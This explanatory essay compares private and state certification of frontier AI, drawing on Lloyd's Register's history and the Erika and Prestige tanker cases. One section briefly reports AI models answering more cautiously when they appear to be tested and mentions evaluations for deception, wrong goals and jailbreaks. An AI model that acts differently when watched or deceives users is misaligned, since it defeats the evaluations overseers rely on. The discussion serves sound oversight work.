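# Who should certify frontier AI: private certification bodies or state laboratories

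## Certification and the choice facing frontier AI

Certification is a formal statement, by a body other than the maker, that a product or a firm meets a standard. Ships, electrical appliances, aircraft and medical implants commonly need such a statement before buyers, insurers or governments will accept them. In some industries a private company does the certifying, usually for a fee that the maker pays, and in others a government agency does it with its own staff.

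Governments now have to choose between these arrangements, or combine them, for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. So far the developers, the companies that train the models, have largely judged for themselves whether a model is safe. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to distrust companies that assess themselves, given how self-assessment has gone in other industries. (Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that would do the outside checking.) If someone else is to judge, governments have to decide who that should be and whether the evaluation should be binding, meaning that its result determines by law whether a company may develop, use or release a model.

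### The terms

According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025), people in AI policy use "evaluation", "audit" and "assurance" almost interchangeably, so the words risk losing their meaning. The example of an electric kettle is enough to show how the main terms differ.

An evaluation tests what a product does. For example, a technician might boil a kettle several hundred times and measure how hot the handle gets. That temperature alone does not settle whether the kettle is good enough. An audit is an outside check of whether a company's practices and claims meet a stated standard. An auditor might visit the factory to see whether the maker checks the wiring of every hundredth kettle, as its manual promises. Under the definitions in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary of the testing trade, the requirements must exist before the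 audit begins.

If the results are good, the test house issues a certificate for that model of kettle, which is called certification. When the maker issues the same statement about its own kettle, the trade calls it a declaration. In accreditation, another body examines the test house and formally recognises it as competent, impartial and consistent in its work. A licence is the state's permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. A government might license the kettle's seller or the test house. Licensing the test house serves much the same purpose as accreditation, and some laws use one term to mean the other.

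ISO/IEC state that a certificate gives no contractual or legal guarantee of its own. It gains legal force when a law attaches a consequence to it, for instance by banning the sale of kettles that lack one.

An outside consultant who audits a factory on the maker's behalf and under the maker's control still counts as the maker in the ISO/IEC scheme. The scheme also distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the result. A test house can have its own owners and building and take no orders from a kettle company, yet still have a strong interest in the company's kettle passing.

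### The jobs within certification

It is tempting to ask whether certification should be private or public as though it were a single task. It is at least five.

Certification involves five tasks. The first is writing the standard, which may be done by the certifier itself, a trade association or a government. A poor standard can undermine every later step. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. The second task is gathering evidence by testing samples, reading records and interviewing staff, and the third is judging whether that evidence meets the standard. The fourth is acting on the verdict by issuing or refusing the certificate, or by suspending or withdrawing it later if the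 product changes for the worse. A private certifier can withdraw its own certificate, but generally only a state can order goods off the market. The fifth task is checking the certifier.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, used a shorter division (developing the audit, collecting evidence, judging it) to compare nine American inspection regimes, and found that who does each step varies by industry. In civil aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio-frequency devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors. Pharmaceutical companies have to run clinical trials of their own products, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets the framework for those trials (Tech Policy Press, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*), so the state decides what kind of evidence counts.

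Stein and colleagues found that public bodies tend to do more of the work where four things are high: the potential harm to outsiders, the uncertainty about the risk, the cost of verifying a company's claims, and the sensitivity of the information an auditor would see. They think advanced AI scores high on these. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of models, above all those that need access to a model's internal workings. A private market under public oversight could handle audits of governance and security, as well as tests that need only the model's answers. Stein and colleagues recorded who does what in each industry but did not measure how well it works. Their study shows that the work can be split between public and private bodies, but judging whether a given split keeps people safe requires looking at the histories of particular industries.

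### The client-pays model

Much private certification uses the client-pays model, in which the firm seeking certification chooses and pays its certifier. Under this model, the firm that profits from the product bears the cost rather than the taxpayer, and certifiers can hire quickly when demand grows. However, a strict certifier may lose the client.

An example with invented figures shows the financial incentive to pass a doubtful product. Suppose a test house earns $100,000 a year from a kettle maker and gets a borderline result. If it refuses the certificate, there is an even chance that the maker will take its business to a rival for the next five years, so refusal costs the test house $250,000 on average. If it grants the certificate, there is perhaps a 1% chance that the kettle will injure people and that somebody will trace the injury to a lax test, which would cost the test house $10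 million. Granting the certificate therefore costs $100,000 on average, so the test house does better financially by passing the kettle. This calculation counts the injuries only to the extent that the victims can make the test house pay.

A certifier can favour a client without being corrupt. Brundage and colleagues describe this bias as "conscious or unconscious", and an honest person can lean either way on a borderline result. Even if only one of five rival certifiers is known to be lenient, makers with kettles that might fail elsewhere will find it.

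Each of the usual restraints works on a different part of the sum:

- Reputation adds to the cost of a wrong pass, since buyers stop trusting a mark that has failed them.
- Liability adds to the same cost through the courts.
- Accreditation raises the chance that somebody notices a lax test, possibly before anyone gets hurt.
- Rotation, a rule that clients must change certifier every few years, shrinks the stream of future fees that a refusal puts at risk.
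- A payer other than the client takes the fee out of the client's hands. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a pool of money that a regulator administers, a levy on the whole industry, and business customers in high-stakes sectors.

A firm can also pay for an inspection without choosing the inspector, for example if it pays a fixed fee into a shared fund and someone else assigns the inspector.

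A client can withhold access as well as money. An AI evaluator that takes no fee still needs the developer to give it access, and will want access to the next model too. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can put implicit pressure on evaluators to avoid findings that would jeopardise their access. A state laboratory has no client to lose, but it also depends on the developer's goodwill unless a law guarantees its access.

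### What a frontier evaluation examines

Frontier evaluations assess both a product and the company that makes it. The best-developed tests look for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could give real help to someone who wanted to make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer networks. Others examine how the model tends to behave when nobody has asked it for anything harmful, particularly whether it deceives its users or pursues the wrong goal. Evaluators also test the safeguards by looking for "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's refusals. Security evaluations cover how well the company protects user data and the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run. Governance evaluations cover how the company decides that a model is ready, who can stop a release, and what the company does with models that it uses internally and never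 sells.

Outside scrutiny of frontier AI companies is uneven. Brundage and colleagues report that when developers share non-public information with evaluators, the work centres on capabilities and increasingly on behaviour. As of January 2026, they knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit deserves. These range from the lowest level, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, to the highest, where the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

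A frontier model is harder to certify than a kettle for three reasons. First, there is no agreed standard for a rigorous audit, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in September 2026, so certifiers would have to begin without the standard their work depends on. Second, developers keep changing their models and the software around them, so an accurate finding can become misleading within weeks. Third, a model may respond differently when it is being tested. Krywko describes experiments by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, in which researchers kept the task the same and varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI lab.

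### Where matters stand in December 2026

Private auditing of frontier developers is still mostly voluntary. Under an accord with the White House, six companies have promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Government institutes in Britain and the United States test models before release and have found problems that developers then repaired, but the legal force of government testing is in dispute. Proposals for a single American testing body leave open how it would be financed and whether developers could refuse it access, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Legislators have also taken up the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that a government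 would license to assess AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create national licences for IVOs, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). California's governor signed two laws on 9 September, one setting criteria for designating private verifiers and the other barring unregistered auditors from covered work from 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

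### Questions to ask of any certifier

Other industries have long made these choices, some for centuries, and sometimes badly. Ships and breast implants have little in common with each other or with AI models, but the same questions apply to whoever certifies them.

- Who chose the certifier? It may have been the firm, a regulator, a buyer or an insurer. A firm that picks its own judge can look for a mild one, whoever pays.
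- Who paid, and could the payer stop paying after an unwelcome verdict?
- Who checked the certifier's work? An accreditor that reads the certifier's paperwork will catch different faults from one that retests the products.
- Who was liable when the certificate turned out to be wrong? The maker, the certifier and the state are all candidates, and sometimes the answer is nobody.
- How did the failure come to light? The certifier may have found it in a routine recheck. Otherwise it took a rival, an employee, a journalist or an accident.

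## How Lloyd's Register became an authority on ship safety

London merchants and underwriters founded Lloyd's Register in 1760. It was the first classification society, a private body that sets technical rules for ships and surveys ships against them. At first it had no building rules and sold a list of ships to the people who insured and hired them. It began to set rules for how shipyards should build only after seventy years, a bitter split and near-bankruptcy.

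### A list for insurers

An eighteenth-century underwriter took on the risk of a voyage in return for a premium, so he needed to know whether the ship was sound. He could inspect it himself or rely on second-hand reports. Many underwriters did business at Edward Lloyd's coffee house in Lombard Street, which gave its name to both Lloyd's Register and the insurance market, Lloyd's of London. Wright (2024), in *The Humber Outport*, stresses that the two organisations are separate and that the Register has never sold insurance.

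The first Register Book came out in 1764. It listed each ship's timber, place of building, repairs, cargo depth and guns, according to the University of Oxford's *The "A1" Reputation of the Lloyd's Register of Shipping*. It also graded each ship, though the committee took some years to settle on a notation. According to the Lloyd's Register Foundation, the charity that now owns the company, the 1764 book used a vowel from A to U for the hull and G, M or B (good, middling or bad) for the equipment. By 1775 a number from 1 to 4 had replaced the equipment letter. "A1" therefore meant that both hull and equipment were of the best class, and a fine hull with poor rigging would get an A and a higher number.

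Subscriptions to the book funded the surveyors, according to Lloyd's Register's own history, and owners paid nothing to have a ship included. Underwriters held nearly all the seats on the eleven-member committee, which fined any subscriber who showed the book to an outsider.

The arrangement gave the Register a good reason not to grade ships too generously, since an underwriter who trusted an inflated grade would charge too little and then pay for the wreck. It did less to prevent overly harsh grades, because a low grade could justify a high premium and shipowners had almost no voice on the committee.

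### The Red Book and the Green Book

In 1797 the committee made a ship's class depend entirely on its age and where it was built. A ship built on the Thames could stay in the first class for thirteen years, while the same ship from a northern port could stay for only eight. Provincial yards were then building more than 40% of new ships, and the rule treated even Canadian ships better than theirs. Lloyd's Register now calls the discrimination arbitrary in a guide to its early volumes.

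The rule also rewarded bad building, as Probert (1999) explains in *The Humanitarian, Technical and Political Response to Shipwreck*. Timber quality did not count, so a larch hull earned as many years in the first class as an English oak hull, which lasts far longer in water. When the years ran out, the ship dropped to the second class however well its owner had kept it, and in many trades nobody would hire a second-class ship. An owner did best to build cheaply, sell when the term ended and build again. The buyer had little reason to pay for repairs, because none could restore the ship to the first class.

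Shipowners answered in 1799 with a register of their own. People called it the Red Book, after its cover, and called the underwriters' register the Green Book. In 1800 the Green Book had 233 subscribers and the Red Book had 125. Within a year the Red Book listed more ships, though most ships appeared in both. The underwriters withdrew some of their less controversial changes and in 1810 cut their price to match their rival's.

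Neither book earned enough to cover its costs. In 1829 the underwriters admitted that they had lost an average of £500 a year for twenty years, and they raised the subscription from eight guineas to ten (a guinea was £1.05). By 1833 the Green Book had only 163 subscribers and £1,000 left. The Red Book had 75 subscribers, and shipowners were paying to keep it going.

### What competition did to the grades

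The Oxford case study concludes that competition made classification less accurate. Its evidence is mostly the opinion of people in shipping at the time, who thought both registers were grading for political reasons, applying different standards in different ports and supervising their surveyors badly.

Wreck figures give the charge some support. The counts Probert gives from the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List average about 370 British ships stranded or wrecked a year in 1816–18 and 524 in 1833–35. A bigger fleet does not obviously explain the rise, since British merchant tonnage did not pass its 1815 level for about twenty years. But the counts are incomplete, and Probert also blames incompetent masters, storms and the habits of marine insurance. The classification rules he blames are those of 1797, which the underwriters adopted before they had a competitor.

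The Red Book softened those rules by taking some account of quality, but age still decided a ship's grade. According to *The Lloyd's Register Archive* (Wilcox, Phillipson and colleagues, 2025), a new ship held the first class for a term that depended on its timber and where it was built, from twelve years for Indian teak down to four for Nova Scotian fir.

Wilcox and colleagues also counted the grades year by year. If the shipowners' register had given easy grades to please shipowners, its share of first-class ships should have risen, but it fell from 53% in 1809 to 37% in 1833. This is a rough test, because first-class status expired with age, so an ageing fleet would produce the same decline. Ten points of the decline also came between 1822 and 1823, which looks more like a change of practice than a change in the ships. There are no matching tables for the Green Book. Still, the figures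 show no sign of grade inflation at the top, and there was little reason to expect any, because owners were not paying for their grades.

Having two registers more likely did harm by leaving both short of money, since they were splitting an income that might not have supported one. A committee of inquiry in 1826 blamed the system's evils chiefly on the lack of a proper survey, which it attributed to the registers' inability to pay "independent and competent Surveyors". Probert thinks this shortage of money, more than any admission of fault, drove the two sides to merge.

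### The settlement of 1834

The united body, Lloyd's Register of British and Foreign Shipping, had a committee of eight merchants, eight underwriters and eight shipowners. Shipowners now had a say, but two-thirds of the seats belonged to people who stood to lose cargo or money if a bad ship got a good grade. Liverpool's shipowners and underwriters wanted a share of the London committee's authority and launched a rival register in 1835. They gave it up about ten years later in return for a branch committee with limited powers.

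The new Society did not carry over the old grades. It insisted on surveying every ship afresh, and in 1836 it listed 49% of the 13,161 ships in its book as unclassed. By 1839 it had dropped the ships that no surveyor had seen. Of the 10,204 that remained, 17% still had no class, because they had failed the survey or later lost their grade. Wilcox and colleagues set out what the new grades meant:

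| Hull grade | What the ship was fit to carry |
|---|---|
| A | Dry and perishable cargoes to any part of the world; within its prescribed age or restored after it |
| Æ | Perishable cargoes, though past its prescribed age; subject to regular surveys |
| E | Cargoes that seawater would not damage, to any part of the world |
| I | The same cargoes, on short voyages within Europe |

Age still mattered, but an owner could now keep an A by restoring the ship, so good repair finally earned something.

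The Society also published rules for shipbuilding, which grew to eighty-one sections and covered details as small as the salting of seventeen kinds of timber. No law required shipyards to follow them. Ships that met the rules had fewer inspections and lower premiums, while the Society listed any that departed from them in its book as "experimental", which worried insurers. These incentives led most British builders to comply. The Society issued 271 certificates in 1837 and 1,206 in 1842.

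The Society depended on its surveyors and tried to make them hard to bribe. It paid its first Principal Surveyor £500 a year, about what a doctor or lawyer earned, and its other full-time surveyors £150 to £200, when skilled workers in the city earned about £50. It forbade surveyors to own shares in the ships they inspected. At first, these terms covered only some of the surveyors. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Lists of Surveyors* counts 63 surveyors in 1834, of whom only 13 worked exclusively for the Society. The other 50 could run their own businesses, and the surveyor at Portsmouth was still trading as a coal merchant in 1839.

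The Society moved surveyors from port to port so that they would not grow too close to local shipbuilders, but only from around 1850, according to the employment records checked in *Local knowledge, global change* (Jones, 2023). Accounts of the reforms often mention this practice, and the Oxford case study places it among the early measures. Most of the first recruits were local men who stayed where they were. In Sunderland the Society hired a shipbuilder who had nearly gone bankrupt the year before. The 1840 will of its Plymouth surveyor left his wife his shares in ships, despite the ban.

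From about 1850 the Society moved its surveyors repeatedly and raised their pay with each move. Henry Boolds joined in London in 1855 on £150 a year, served at Newcastle, Greenock and North Shields, and was earning £700 when he finished. A Visitation Committee of senior officials, set up in 1840, toured the ports to spot-check the surveyors' work. After one visit to Stockton, it reported that the local surveyor knew his duty well but that £100 a year was too little to support his position.

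In 1855 the Society dismissed its surveyor at Dundee after twenty-one years. More than fifty shipowners met to defend him and sent a deputation to London, insisting that he had never taken a bribe. Jones found no proof of corruption, and the surveyor may simply have been fair. But a certifier has some reason for concern when the people it inspects are so anxious to keep their inspector. The Society replaced him with an exclusive surveyor on £300.

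### How a class survey works

From 1834 a surveyor had to inspect a new ship at three set stages of its construction, because the planking would soon hide the frame. He sent a report to London, where clerks and technical staff checked it and a classification sub-committee set the ship's grade. The chairman decided most cases himself and left the difficult ones to the full sub-committee, which met twice a week. People who might never have met the builder therefore judged the evidence gathered by a surveyor who knew him.

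Ships had to be surveyed regularly to keep their class. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *19th century Register Books* explains that the 1863 rules for iron ships required a special survey every four years for the best grade, every three for the second and every two for the third. In 1870 the top grade became 100A1. The Register Book printed the date of the last survey under each ship's grade, so readers could see how old the assessment was.

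The modern survey works in much the same way. The society approves the drawings, its surveyors attend the yard and test the materials, and the finished ship enters class. Surveyors then inspect the ship every year, with a more thorough survey around the middle of each five-year cycle. At the renewal survey that ends the cycle, they examine the hull out of the water and measure how much steel has corroded away. A surveyor who finds a defect sets a date for the repair. If the owner misses it, the society can suspend the ship's class, which usually puts its insurance and its right to trade at risk.

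### When shipowners began to pay

Subscriptions were unlikely to cover the cost of surveys on this scale. The new Society had 721 subscribers in 1834, three times as many as the two old registers had together, but it charged only three guineas for its book, less than a third of the Green Book's last price. That would have brought in roughly £2,300, and London's four large marine insurance companies agreed to pay another £420 between them. The full-time surveyors alone cost roughly £2,000 to £3,000 a year at the salaries above, and the Society also had to pay fifty part-time surveyors, a printer and any clerks. Lloyd's insurers gave £1,000 to help set up the survey system, according to The Original Record's *Owners of British Merchantmen*, but a gift of that size would not have lasted long.

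The gap left survey fees as the obvious source of income. It is hard to say when fees overtook subscriptions, because the minutes of the Society's finance sub-committee have not survived. In 1854 the shipbuilder George Marshall wrote to the Society about the tonnage and fees for one of his ships, in a letter now in the Lloyd's Register Foundation's archive. By the late nineteenth century, the key to the Register Book gave non-payment of fees as a reason for withdrawing a ship's class.

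At some point in those decades, shipowners who wanted good grades replaced the people who relied on the grades as the Society's main customers. This was the client-pays model, and owners could increasingly go to other societies, such as Bureau Veritas, founded in Antwerp in 1828.

The Society was willing to act against the wishes of the shipowners who now paid it. In 1874 it made a minimum freeboard (the height of the deck above the waterline) a condition of class, even though owners wanted to use the space for cargo. The owners of one steamer sued in 1878 after the Society suspended their ship's class. They lost, and the judge held that the Society's chief duty was to the public who travelled and sent goods by sea, not to shipowners. Merchants and underwriters still sat on the committee, which may help explain why the Society could risk offending shipowners.

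### Iron and steel

Critics had a better case when they called the Society slow. It listed its first two iron ships in its register in 1838, marked as experimental, but a special committee did not draw up rules for iron until 1853–55. In 1863 the Society refused to class a ship with a steel hull because its surveyors thought steel was brittle and unreliable. It accepted steel in 1867, and by 1888, 90% of the ships it classed were steel.

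Wright found that the Society's official history of 1884 described its early committees as "far behind the times" in admitting steamers, and that the 1934 edition toned this down to "slow". The change is a reason to read the four main histories with caution, since the Society or its staff produced all of them.

There was a case for waiting to set detailed rules, because nobody yet knew which designs would last. Early steamers capsized and sank often enough to alarm the public, and the *W.S. Lindsay*, launched in 1852 as the largest iron ship yet built, proved unstable on her first voyage. Rules fixed in the 1830s might have locked in poor designs. The Society instead let builders experiment, watched which ships survived and wrote the successful methods into its rules. But this left insurers and passengers without a dependable grade for the newest ships when those ships were most dangerous.

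Competition seems to have made Lloyd's Register adapt sooner. In 1862 Liverpool's underwriters, tired of the Society's caution, started a register for iron vessels alone. The Society introduced its new iron-ship classes in 1863 and accepted steel in 1867. It began appointing engineers as surveyors in 1874, and within ten years they made up more than a third of its technical staff. In 1885 it absorbed the Liverpool register. The timing does not prove that competition caused the reforms, but in this case a competitor that understood the new technology better appears to have improved the older body.

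### How states came to rely on class

In 1836 a House of Commons committee on shipwrecks argued that standard building rules would improve British ships. Parliament consulted Lloyd's Register in 1839 on how to prevent wrecks, and later turned some of the Register's requirements into law.

The Society first became an authority on anchor cables. In 1862 it decided to require tested cables on the ships it classed, and it opened a testing works. An 1864 law made testing to the Society's specifications compulsory. Less scrupulous test houses soon appeared, and by 1871 the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for shipping, was asking the Society to do all the testing because it trusted nobody else to be impartial. The episode is better evidence against competing certifiers than the rivalry between the Red and Green Books. The law had created customers who needed a pass but had no particular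 use for an accurate test, and some test houses gave them easy passes.

Rules on freeboard, the height of the deck above the water, developed in a similar way. The Society's rule was three inches of freeboard for every foot of depth in the hold. An Act of 1890 made the rule law as the "load line", the mark on the hull that the water must not cover. The government authorised three organisations, including the Society, to survey ships for it, so private surveyors' decisions now had the force of law. Many other countries agreed to exempt ships in the Society's class from their own inspections. By 1888 the Society classed 58% of the world's shipping capacity, so a government that relied on it did not have to pay for its own surveyors in every large port.

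International treaties later extended the practice. A ship sails under the law of its flag state, the country where it is registered, and that state must ensure the ship meets the conventions on load lines, safety of life at sea and pollution. Class rules have become closely tied to these conventions, as Baird Maritime notes. The safety convention requires a ship's structure and machinery to meet the rules of a recognised classification society or equivalent national standards. Most flag states also delegate their own inspection work to these private societies, authorising them to carry out the official surveys and issue the certificates. One surveyor may therefore inspect a ship for both the society and the state on a single visit. The owner pays for both inspections and usually picks the society from the flag state's approved list.

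The larger societies, including Lloyd's Register, founded the International Association of Classification Societies in 1968. The association had twelve members in 2024 and, by its own count, they class more than 90% of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage. It agrees minimum technical requirements that each member must write into its own rules, which limits how far one society can undercut another with weaker rules. It cannot make every surveyor equally strict, and ships have continued to sink while in class, among them the *Erika*, the *Prestige* and *El Faro*.

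## The losses of the Erika, the Prestige and El Faro

All three ships were in class with large, long-established societies when they sank. RINA, the Italian society, had classed the oil tanker *Erika*, which broke in two off Brittany in December 1999. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) had classed the tanker *Prestige*, which sank off north-west Spain in November 2002, and the American cargo ship *El Faro*, which sank near the Bahamas in October 2015 with all 33 people aboard. The surveyors' share of the blame is heaviest for the *Erika* and still in dispute for the *Prestige*. For *El Faro*, it ranks well below the captain's decision to sail close to a hurricane.

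### What surveyors saw in the Erika

The *Erika* was 24 years old when she sank. She had had eight names, three flags, four managers and four classification societies, according to the *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika* by CPEM, the French commission that investigates accidents at sea. CPEM could not establish for certain who owned her. She mostly carried heavy fuel oil, which pollutes far more than petrol or diesel but does not need clean tanks, so older ships tend to carry it.

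The Erika's weak point was a pair of ballast tanks, No. 2 port and No. 2 starboard, which took in seawater when the ship sailed without cargo. The tanks had once carried oil, which protects steel. By the late 1990s they held seawater instead, their coating was almost gone, and condensation caused by heated cargo in the adjacent tanks kept the steel damp. Surveyors recorded the corrosion several times.

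| Date and place | Society | Condition of the hull | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1997, Ravenna | Bureau Veritas | No. 2 tanks unacceptable, with up to 19% of the steel's thickness gone | Replace the worst frames |
| February 1998, Aliaga | RINA | Deck plating 18% to 68% thinner, with holes; cracked frames in the No. 2 tanks | No class without major repairs |
| June to August 1998, Bijela | RINA | Deck on average 14% to 16% thinner, and about 26% in places | Highest class |
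| August 1999, Genoa | RINA | Engine and inert-gas system only | Hull left for later |
| November 1999, Augusta | RINA | Visible thinning under the deck in the No. 2 tanks | Measure it by January 2000 |

The survey at Bijela, a repair yard in Montenegro, was her five-yearly renewal survey, or "special survey". A contractor measured the steel at about 7,000 points, which CPEM considered too few for a ship of that size. In the No. 2 tanks, most of the frames under the deck had lost about a quarter of their thickness, except those that Bureau Veritas had condemned in 1997, which had still lost about a tenth.

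The next hull survey was due by 15 November 1999. RINA's surveyor carried it out a week late, saw that the beams under the deck had thinned, and called for them to be measured later. CPEM remarked that an annual survey does not normally produce such demands, which made them more worrying. Yet an inspector for the oil company Exxon, who was aboard that week, recorded that the RINA surveyor had found "nothing out of the ordinary". A contractor apparently came to take the measurements at the next port, Cartagena, but lacked some of the equipment and postponed the work.

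The *Erika* left Dunkirk in December with 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Its hull began to fail in a storm in the Bay of Biscay on 11 December, and the ship broke in two the next day, less than three weeks after the survey. The French navy rescued the whole crew. The oil fouled several hundred kilometres of coast.

Many countries send their own inspectors aboard visiting foreign ships, a system known as port state control. These inspectors also boarded the *Erika* eight times between April 1996 and November 1999 and detained her twice. Oil companies, which vet tankers before hiring them, inspected her seven times in her last year. None of these inspectors properly examined the ballast tanks, which are hard to enter while a ship is loading or unloading. They relied on documents and on what the captain told them. BP's inspector noted from the 1998 measurements that steel in the No. 2 tanks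 was up to 26% thinner, and BP withheld approval until the owner corrected a list of faults. Ten days later Repsol judged her fit for hire without restriction. The fifteen outside inspections added almost nothing to what the classification societies had found about the condition of her structure.

CPEM concluded that the Erika would not have broken up had she been as seaworthy as the societies claimed 20 days earlier, according to MarineLink's *Sunken Tanker in State of Corrosion* (2000). Oil & Gas Journal's *French report says corrosion weakened the tanker Erika* (2000) reports that the commission also found parts of her 30% to 50% corroded and criticised the repairs. ITIC's *Erika*, a marine insurer's case note, records that experts appointed by the French courts thought the collapse of the No. 2 tanks was the inevitable result of corrosion.

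RINA's own investigators blamed a crack low in the hull, and thought the people handling the emergency had misjudged it for 18 hours (MarineLink's *RINA Report Deflects Sole Blame In Ship's Loss*). Both accounts could be partly right, since a crack spreads more easily through thin steel. But RINA's version does not explain why a ship in its highest class would crack in a winter storm in the Bay of Biscay.

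### Changing class to escape a strict society

Class-hopping means moving a ship to another classification society to escape the first one's demands. Members of the International Association of Classification Societies have a procedure meant to prevent this, which requires the new society to adopt the old one's outstanding demands and report back on them.

The *Erika*'s record partly fits the pattern. Bureau Veritas had condemned part of the ship's No. 2 tanks in 1997. The five-year certificate it had issued expired on 4 June 1998, when the next special survey was due. The owners obtained a short extension so that the ship could reach the yard at Bijela, then transferred her to RINA as she arrived. RINA therefore decided how much steel needed replacing, rather than Bureau Veritas.

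But the RINA surveyor's report in February was at least as harsh as anything from Bureau Veritas, and the ship's manager reacted by dropping a plan to change societies in March. The dates suggest but do not prove that the owner was looking for a more lenient society.

The transfer probably did harm, whatever the motive. RINA was deciding the outcome of the most important survey of the ship's later life just as it gained her as a client, and it had not followed her condition over the years. The procedure for passing on her history did not work well. In November 1999, seventeen months after the transfer, Exxon's inspector found that some of the drawings the procedure required were still missing.

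RINA's actions after the *Erika* sank suggest that it could have been stricter before. The loss prompted internal checks, after which RINA withdrew class from 22 ships, six of them oil tankers, in the first three months of 2000 (MarineLink's *RINA Strikes 22 Ships From Register* (2000)). The ships' owners had been unable or unwilling to meet its standards.

### The Prestige

The *Prestige*, a Bahamas-flagged tanker, passed her last special survey at Guangzhou in 2001, when the yard replaced steel in some of her side tanks. An ABS surveyor examined her again at Dubai in May 2002. That November, the 26-year-old ship was carrying heavy fuel oil from the Baltic to Asia when she began to break up in bad weather. The captain asked for shelter in a Spanish port, but the Spanish authorities had the ship towed out to sea, and she sank in deep water, according to ITIC's *Prestige*.

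The Prestige spilled about 64,000 tonnes of oil, according to De Bruyne's *Tort Law and the Regulation of Classification Societies*. gCaptain, a shipping news site, calls the spill the largest environmental disaster in the history of both Spain and Portugal. Investigators found that nobody had inspected the ship properly before she left St Petersburg, and that refusing her a port had made the damage considerably worse (Courthouse News).

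It is harder to say what surveyors missed on the *Prestige* than on the *Erika*. The Bahamas Maritime Authority's *Prestige Report* considers many possible weaknesses, including corrosion, metal fatigue, damage from contact with other ships, overstressing during cargo work, and the joining of new steel to old. The *Erika* lay in about 120 metres of water, and investigators could study pieces of its hull alongside a written record of thinning steel in the tanks that gave way. Spain had no similarly clear evidence linking a surveyor's records to the hole in the *Prestige*.

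### Why RINA was liable and ABS was not

An international convention governs most claims for oil spilled by tankers. It makes the shipowner pay without proof of fault, up to a limit that insurance covers. In return, it protects various other people who work for the ship from claims, unless they caused the damage on purpose or recklessly, knowing that it would probably result. One of the main points in dispute has been whether this protection covers classification societies.

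France prosecuted RINA for pollution from the Erika. The trial judges convicted it along with the oil company Total and the men who ran the companies that owned and managed the ship, according to a summary in the CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments. The case then went to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2010). RINA's role was unusually broad, since it had classed the ship, issued her official certificates for Malta and certified her manager's safety procedures.

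In its final ruling, the Cour de cassation (2012), France's highest court for such cases, upheld RINA's conviction and held it liable with the other defendants for damages of about €200 million. RINA had argued that it shared Malta's immunity from foreign courts, but the judges held that it had given up that defence by taking part in the case for years without raising it. They also found that RINA had been reckless, so the convention could not protect it. The wreck lay outside French territorial waters, but the court decided that France could still judge the consequences, as UNEP notes in its summary.

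In 2003 Spain sued ABS in New York for $5 billion, alleging negligence. Judge Laura Swain ruled that Spain had to bring the claim in its own courts (FreightWaves' *Spain's suit against ABS dismissed*), but an appeal court sent the case back to her. By 2010 Spain was arguing that ABS had been reckless in certifying a single-hulled tanker as fit to carry fuel oil (FreightWaves' *Court throws out Spain lawsuit against ABS*). Judge Swain dismissed the case again that year, holding that ABS owed Spain no duty to avoid recklessness. The appeal judges ended the case in August 2012 on narrower grounds. They assumed for the sake of argument that a classification society might owe a coastal state such a duty, but found too little evidence that ABS had been reckless.

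The French and American rulings came within a month of each other. Both depended partly on whether the certifier had been reckless, which helps explain why they seem contradictory. A RINA surveyor had gone into the *Erika*'s ballast tanks, seen the thinning steel and let the ship sail. Spain could not prove anything comparable about ABS. It also mattered that France had the powers of a criminal investigation and tried the case where the oil came ashore, while Spain sued in ABS's home country, whose courts had little precedent for holding a certifier liable to third parties.

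In 2018 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the captain of the *Prestige* and the ship's insurer to pay more than €1.5 billion in compensation for the 2002 oil spill, according to Insurance Journal's *Spain Supreme Court Orders $1.7B Compensation for 2002 Prestige Oil Spill* (2018). A captain could not pay that much, so in practice the order fell on the insurer.

France and the 1992 Fund, an intergovernmental fund that compensates victims of tanker spills, are still suing ABS over the *Prestige*. In February 2025 a court in Bordeaux ruled that both had sued too late, because the convention sets a limit of six years from the accident (IOPC Funds, 2025). Both have appealed. The 1992 Fund argues that the convention does not cover claims against third parties such as ABS, and that French law allows ten years, in which case it would have sued two weeks before the deadline (IOPC Funds). More than two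 decades after the spill, no court has decided in this case whether the surveys were good enough.

### When a certifier can claim a state's immunity

In France, the Cour de cassation (2019) had already rejected ABS's claim to the immunity of the Bahamas, for which ABS had issued the ship's official certificates. The court ruled that a state's immunity can cover certification on the state's behalf, but not classification, which the society does under a private contract with the shipowner. France was suing over classification (CMI Database).

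In May 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union took a narrower view of immunity in a case against RINA. A Panamanian ferry, the *Al Salam Boccaccio '98*, had sunk in the Red Sea in 2006, killing about a thousand people, and survivors and victims' relatives sued RINA in Genoa. RINA claimed immunity because it had acted for Panama, but the judges held that acting for a state was not enough. RINA had worked for a fee under a commercial contract and had checked the ship against requirements set by others. The Italian court could therefore hear the case unless it found that RINA had used public powers, meaning powers beyond those of an ordinary private party. The judgment addressed where the claimants could sue and did not decide whether RINA had been careless.

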